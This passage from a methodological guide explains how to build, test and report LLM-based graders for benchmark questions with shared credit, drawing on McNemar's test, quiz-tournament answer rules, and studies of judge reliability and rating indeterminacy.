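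Suppose the instruction makes the grader accept 33 of 1,000 answers it had rejected and reject 5 it had accepted. Measured accuracy rises from 44.5 to 47.3 percent. The test statistic is 28²/38 = 20.6, so a change this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001). A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as unrelated samples would put the standard error at 2.2 points, and the 2.8-point rise would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.2). When only a few verdicts change, an exact version of the test treats each change as a fair coin toss. Six changes in the same direction give p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, while five give 0.06.

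The test shows that the instruction changed the score, but the change could be for the worse. To find out, people need to grade only the 38 answers on which the verdicts differ, because the two prompts are right or wrong together on all the others. They should grade against the full facts, not the short reference list. Suppose that 20 of the 33 newly accepted answers name true co-contributors, the other 13 are wrong, and the 5 newly rejected answers are right. The instruction then corrected 20 verdicts and made 18 correct ones wrong. McNemar's test on those two numbers gives 2²/38 = 0.1, which is far from significant, so there would be no good evidence that the judge had become more accurate.

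Such cases are worth checking by hand. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) compared two memory systems for AI agents. Where the judge had passed one system's answer and failed the other's, one of the paper's authors graded both without knowing which system had written which. Under the stricter of two ways of scoring, both answers were right for 17 of the 141 questions and both were wrong for 18, so a quarter of the apparent differences between the systems were errors by the judge.

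McNemar's test can be overconfident for two reasons. A judge may change some verdicts when rerun with the same prompt, so the developer should first repeat the original prompt and count those changes. The test also assumes that questions are independent, but Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when Colombian municipalities were founded. If a benchmark had a similar cluster about one company's founders, a single factual error by the judge could change dozens of verdicts, and each would count as separate evidence in the test. Resampling whole clusters of related questions avoids this.

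To test whether the instruction affects two models differently, the developer should compare the models' gains question by question. Finding that A's lead is significant with one prompt and not with the other isn't enough, because a small change in the data can push a result across the significance threshold. In the earlier example, the instruction recovers 20 answers for B and 5 for A. If these are 25 different questions, the statistic is 15²/25 = 9, so the instruction seems to favour B (p ≈ 0.003). But if B alone is right on 150 questions and A alone on 140, the statistic for B's new lead is 10²/290 ≈ 0.3, which is too small to show which model knows more.

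## How can a grader for such questions be built and checked?

Quiz organizers have the same grading problem as benchmark developers, and they solve much of it before anyone answers a question. National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), a US company that supplies questions to school and college contests, prints instructions next to each answer on what moderators should accept. A benchmark developer can do the same in six steps, and the first two don't involve a judge.

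### 1. Label each question

Every question about credit needs a label: any-of, all-of or disputed. If the wording doesn't settle how many names an answer needs, the developers should choose a rule before they test any models. Otherwise they could pick the rule that favours a particular model. NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* (2025) similarly require outside events that use them to announce any changes before the tournament begins.

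NAQT underlines the required part of an answer. If several parts are underlined, the player must give all of them, unless the instructions add "accept either underlined portion". With that instruction, "San Francisco" or "Giants" is enough for the San Francisco Giants. These are parts of one name, but the same two rules would also work for a pair of creators, to mark whether an answer must name both or only one.

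NAQT also has an intermediate verdict. If the instructions include "prompt on partial answer", the moderator asks a player who gives part of the answer to be more specific. NAQT's *Official Rules* for online play don't include prompting, and players can never revise an answer that is correct but imprecise. Most benchmarks resemble the online game because the model replies only once.

A developer could add a follow-up question, such as "Did anyone else share this role?" A model that answered "Joe Shuster" could then add Siegel, which would show that it had learned both names. The follow-up might also lead a model to invent a partner for a sole creator, so the developer should also test the follow-up on some works with a single creator.

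Disputed credits are harder to spot. Haas and colleagues looked for conflicting sources using several models with web search, along with the benchmark's original source pages. They removed the questions with conflicting answers, but a developer could instead collect every name the search finds and have a person decide whether those named share the credit or have competing claims to it.

### 2. List the accepted names

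The list should give each accepted person's role and a source for it. The open database Wikidata is a good starting point, because its properties "founded by", "creator" and "discoverer or inventor" can each hold several values. But an entry with only one name may be incomplete. Editors can also mark one value as preferred, and the simplest queries then leave out the others. The developer should request all the values and check them against other sources.

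One reference list in *PEDANTS* is missing several valid answers. The question is when the Golden State Warriors won the NBA championship, and the list has only 2015 and 2017. The team also won in 1975, 2018 and 2022, and it won two earlier titles as the Philadelphia Warriors. The list may be too old to include 2018 and 2022, but that doesn't explain why 1975 is missing. Whether the Philadelphia titles count is a matter of definition, which somebody has to settle before the judge uses the list.

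A good list helps most when the judge doesn't know the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on difficult questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. Without a reference answer, Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with people (where 1 is perfect) was 0.62 on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on those it couldn't. With reference answers that people had written or corrected, agreement rose to 0.74 and 0.72. For questions about shared credit, this suggests that it is more useful to research obscure works than well-known ones such as Superman.

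The team also checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. A list of co-founders that a model writes from memory needs the same check.

The list should keep aliases separate from co-contributors. NAQT uses "or" for an answer that is completely equivalent and "accept" for one that isn't equivalent but is acceptable because of the question's wording. In that style, the entry for "Who created Superman?" could be:

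The grader should accept Jerry (or Jerome) Siegel, Joe (or Joseph) Shuster, or both together. It should not accept Harry Donenfeld, the publisher, or Wayne Boring, a later artist.

Unlike a plain list of acceptable answers, this shows that Siegel and Shuster are two people who can appear in the same answer. It also names the people the judge is most likely to accept by mistake.

### 3. Write the rule and examples into the prompt

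The prompt can now use a closed instruction with the names filled in. A program should insert only the rule that matches the question's label, so the judge doesn't have to work out which rule applies.

Each rule needs at least one accepted example and one rejected example that differ in a single respect. For an any-of question, the accepted answer could be "Joe Shuster" and the rejected answer "Joe Shuster and Bob Kane". For an all-of question, the accepted answer could be "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster" and the rejected answer "Joe Shuster". The developer should take the examples from questions outside the benchmark so that they don't reveal test cases to the judge.

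Mistakes in a prompt's examples can teach the judge the wrong rule. The GPT-4 prompt in *PEDANTS* has one example for each of seven rules. One, meant to show that a right answer may be missing from the reference list, accepts 2016 as a year the Warriors won the championship, but they lost that year's final. Another rejects "The Late Show" when the reference answer is "The Late Show with James Corden". The rejection is right because Corden's programme was *The Late Late Show*, but the misprint makes it look as though the answer failed for leaving out the host.

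#### A grader made from quiz rules

*PEDANTS*, first released as PANDA, mainly contributes a small program that grades answers without a language model. Its seven rules come from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, NAQT and an earlier research competition, and cover things such as aliases, exact numbers and extra detail.

Under the rule on incomplete answers, the grader accepts a less detailed reply if it contains the essential information the question requires, so "Alexander Fleming" is enough when the reference answer is "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming". The rule doesn't settle whether "Joe Shuster" is enough, because the dispute is about what the question requires. NAQT's answer lines can settle it because they include instructions for individual questions.

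The program first uses one classifier to predict the type of question ("who", "when" and so on) and another to predict which rule applies. A final classifier then combines these predictions with the words in the answers and how far they overlap. "Joseph Biden" and "Joe Biden" have an overlap score (F1) of 0.5, as do "2021" and "Jan 20, 2021". The program can learn to accept the first match and reject the second, because names may vary but dates must be exact.

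It grades 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120, but it was more dependable.

The program's seventh rule accepts a right answer that isn't on the reference list, such as a co-contributor the list omits. The classifier assigned none of the test answers to this rule, which the paper takes as a sign that the rule isn't useful. More likely, the classifier can't recognize such answers. It mostly compares words, and "Joe Shuster" has none in common with "Jerry Siegel". The facts needed to accept such an answer have to come from the list or from a judge that already has them.

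#### Does the judge need more than one prompt?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared five ways of using a judge. The simplest, the single rubric, puts the instructions and the scoring scale into one prompt and calls the judge once. The others split the rubric into criteria, checked required items one at a time, had a model rewrite the rubric, or searched automatically for better wording. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from expert grades, as a percentage of the scoring scale. The "split" column combines the two methods that divide the task, because each benchmark used only one of them.

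| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split | Rewritten | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| DNA-ordering tasks | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on all four. Dev and colleagues also report that error fell by 9 to 25 percentage points, but they were comparing a stronger judge with weaker ones that used the same single rubric. The reduction therefore measures the benefit of a better model rather than a simpler method.

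It is unclear how far the result extends to short factual answers. Dev and colleagues distinguish their tasks from datasets with fixed labels and objectively correct answers. Their explanations for the failures could apply to both kinds of task, since rewriting may add noise to a rubric and automatic optimization may overfit its artificial training examples. But breaking up the task has worked well for short answers. Gekhman and colleagues' small judge needed a step-by-step procedure, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran got better verdicts on lists by grading one pair of items at a time.

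The biology results show the same pattern for weaker judges. Some questions had as many as 22 criteria, and checking them one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3 to 15.5 percent, although it slightly raised GPT-4.1's. The team didn't test any reasoning models. A single prompt is a sensible default for a strong judge with a list of two or three names. Separate checks may be justified if the judge is small or the list is long.

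### 4. Test the judge on hard cases

A random sample of answers contains few that involve shared credit, so the developer needs a test set made mostly of difficult replies. For "Who founded Apple?" under an any-of rule, it could include these:

| Reply | Difficulty | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Steve Wozniak" | One founder alone | Correct |
| "Mike Markkula" | Wrong role (an early investor) | Incorrect |
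| "Steve Wozniak and Bill Gates" | A true name with a false one | Incorrect |
| "Steve Jobs, Bill Gates or Paul Allen" | A list of guesses | Incorrect |

The set should also contain wrong answers to questions with only one contributor, since a rule about shared credit can affect those verdicts too.

The developer should report errors separately for each kind of reply. Even a perfect result on a small group is weak evidence. A judge that makes mistakes on 10 percent of lone co-contributors would get 30 out of 30 right about 4 percent of the time. If the judge makes no mistakes on 100 replies, its error rate is unlikely to be much above 3 percent. The developer can't simply use these rates to correct the benchmark's overall score, because the set contains far more hard cases than the benchmark does.

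One such set comes from *Jeopardy!*. *PEDANTS* used a fan-run archive to collect 504 answers on which the show had reversed its first ruling, half of them finally ruled correct and half incorrect. One contestant named Uranus as the third-largest planet when the expected answer was Neptune. The show eventually accepted Uranus because it is wider than Neptune, though less massive. On at least 45 of the 504 answers, all seven grading methods in the study disagreed with the experts.

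Human annotators also need a procedure. In the same study, pairs of annotators with written rules disagreed on 801 of 6,626 answers (12.1 percent), and the researchers had to break the ties. Annotators for a test of shared credit should see both the question's label and the full facts.

#### When either verdict is reasonable

Some replies remain doubtful even then. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater may consider more than one verdict reasonable. It calls this *rating indeterminacy*, which differs from ordinary disagreement, where each rater is sure of one verdict but the verdicts differ.

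Most annotation tasks hide it by making people choose one verdict. Suppose two groups grade "Joe Shuster" as an answer to "Who created Superman?" without knowing which rule applies. Those who would accept either verdict choose at random:

| Verdicts the grader considers reasonable | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "correct" | 50% | 65% |
| Only "incorrect" | 20% | 35% |
| Either | 30% | 0% |
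| **Choose "correct" when forced to pick one** | **65%** | **65%** |

The two groups' forced choices are identical, although nearly a third of group A is undecided and nobody in group B is. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the underlying opinions unless the instructions specify what to do when both verdicts seem right. They recommend asking raters for a *response set*, every verdict they consider reasonable.

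Forcing people to choose one verdict per reply can change which judge looks best. Suppose 60 of 100 replies have one clear verdict and 40 could go either way, and people who must choose mark all 40 "incorrect". Judge X gets 58 of the clear replies right and marks the 40 "correct", while judge Y gets 50 of the clear replies right and marks the 40 "incorrect". X agrees with the forced choices on 58 percent of replies, and Y agrees on 90 percent. If any reasonable verdict counts as agreement, X has 98 percent and Y still has 90. If the developers then adopt an any-of rule that makes all 40 replies correct, Y is right on only 50 of the 100 replies.

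The researchers found a similar result when they compared eight judges that rated the toxicity of online comments. Mistral Small ranked best by response sets but second worst by forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ranked best by forced choice, was 30 percent less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected by response sets.

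These results partly depend on assumptions about how often a rater who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other. The researchers had no response sets from people, so they used a range of such assumptions to reconstruct them from forced choices. The tasks also included judgments of fluency and relevance, which are more subjective than short factual answers.

Labelling the questions should remove much of the indeterminacy in shared credit, because annotators will then know whether one name is enough. They should be able to mark both verdicts in the remaining cases, such as whether an early employee counts as a founder. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that just 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

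Dropping the doubtful items from a test of shared credit would be a mistake, because it could remove the replies that the test is meant to cover. Krumdick and colleagues had three annotators grade each answer and removed the 13 percent on which there was no consensus or the consensus was "Not Sure". That makes sense for finance questions written to have one clear answer.

### 5. Read the verdicts that change

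The developer now grades the models' real replies with both the strict prompt and the new one, and has people read every reply whose verdict changes. The readers shouldn't know which prompt produced which verdict.

Some verdicts will change by chance from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that judges' scores for generated text varied between runs, in the worst cases almost arbitrarily. If a judge accepts a reply 70 percent of the time, two runs on that reply will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

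Haas and colleagues used this instability by having the original SimpleQA judge grade each reply ten times at a temperature of 2.0. Four kinds of reply stood out among those with the most divided verdicts: right answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist, and evasive replies. For example, one question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, and an evasive reply said "a very long time."

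Shared credit wasn't among the four, probably because the team had already removed questions with more than one distinct answer. A developer who keeps such questions could use the same method to find wording that confuses the judge. A judge is much more consistent at the low temperatures that benchmarks normally use, so the splits aren't error rates.

Repeated grading also misses errors that the judge makes every time. If the reference answer is "Jerry Siegel", a judge may reject "Joe Shuster" ten times out of ten. Comparing the two prompts reveals that error if the new one accepts Shuster. Neither method finds replies that the judge consistently misgrades under both prompts, so people should also check a random sample of the unchanged verdicts.

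Reading the changed verdicts can expose faults in the new rule. Haas and colleagues show several old and new verdicts side by side, including one on a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the new rule rightly accepts a reply that is off by 46. But it would also accept any number from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, which is hard to reconcile with the word "exact".

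### 6. Publish both scores

A strict score counts only the names in the original reference answers, while a lenient score also credits co-contributors. Publishing both lets readers see how much of a model's result depends on the rule. An older example comes from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, in which people graded answers that had to come with a supporting document. NIST's *QA Judgments* describes a strict score that counted a right answer as wrong if its document didn't support it, and a lenient score that counted the same answer as correct. Both scores came from the same human judgments, so inconsistent grading couldn't cause the difference between them.

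A benchmark can get the same advantage by having its judge record the names in each reply, as DeepSearchQA's judge does with list items, instead of choosing a score. The developer should report the difference for each question label and publish how many of the changed verdicts people found to be wrong.

Other researchers also need the full prompt, the lists of names and the exact version of the judge. *PEDANTS* warns that updates to models available only through a company's servers can make grades inconsistent over time. Haas and colleagues print their whole prompt, with the changes from SimpleQA's marked in red, and identify the judge by its dated name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Publishing the tested models' replies as well would let others regrade them after the company retires that judge.

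Some mistakes will get past all these checks, so there should be a way to challenge a verdict. In NAQT tournaments, some of a moderator's decisions are open to protest, and the tournament director can consult outside experts before ruling. A benchmark's developers could handle complaints about missing co-founders in the same way. Each time they correct the list, they should give it a new version number and regrade every model's stored replies, so that models tested before and after the correction remain comparable.
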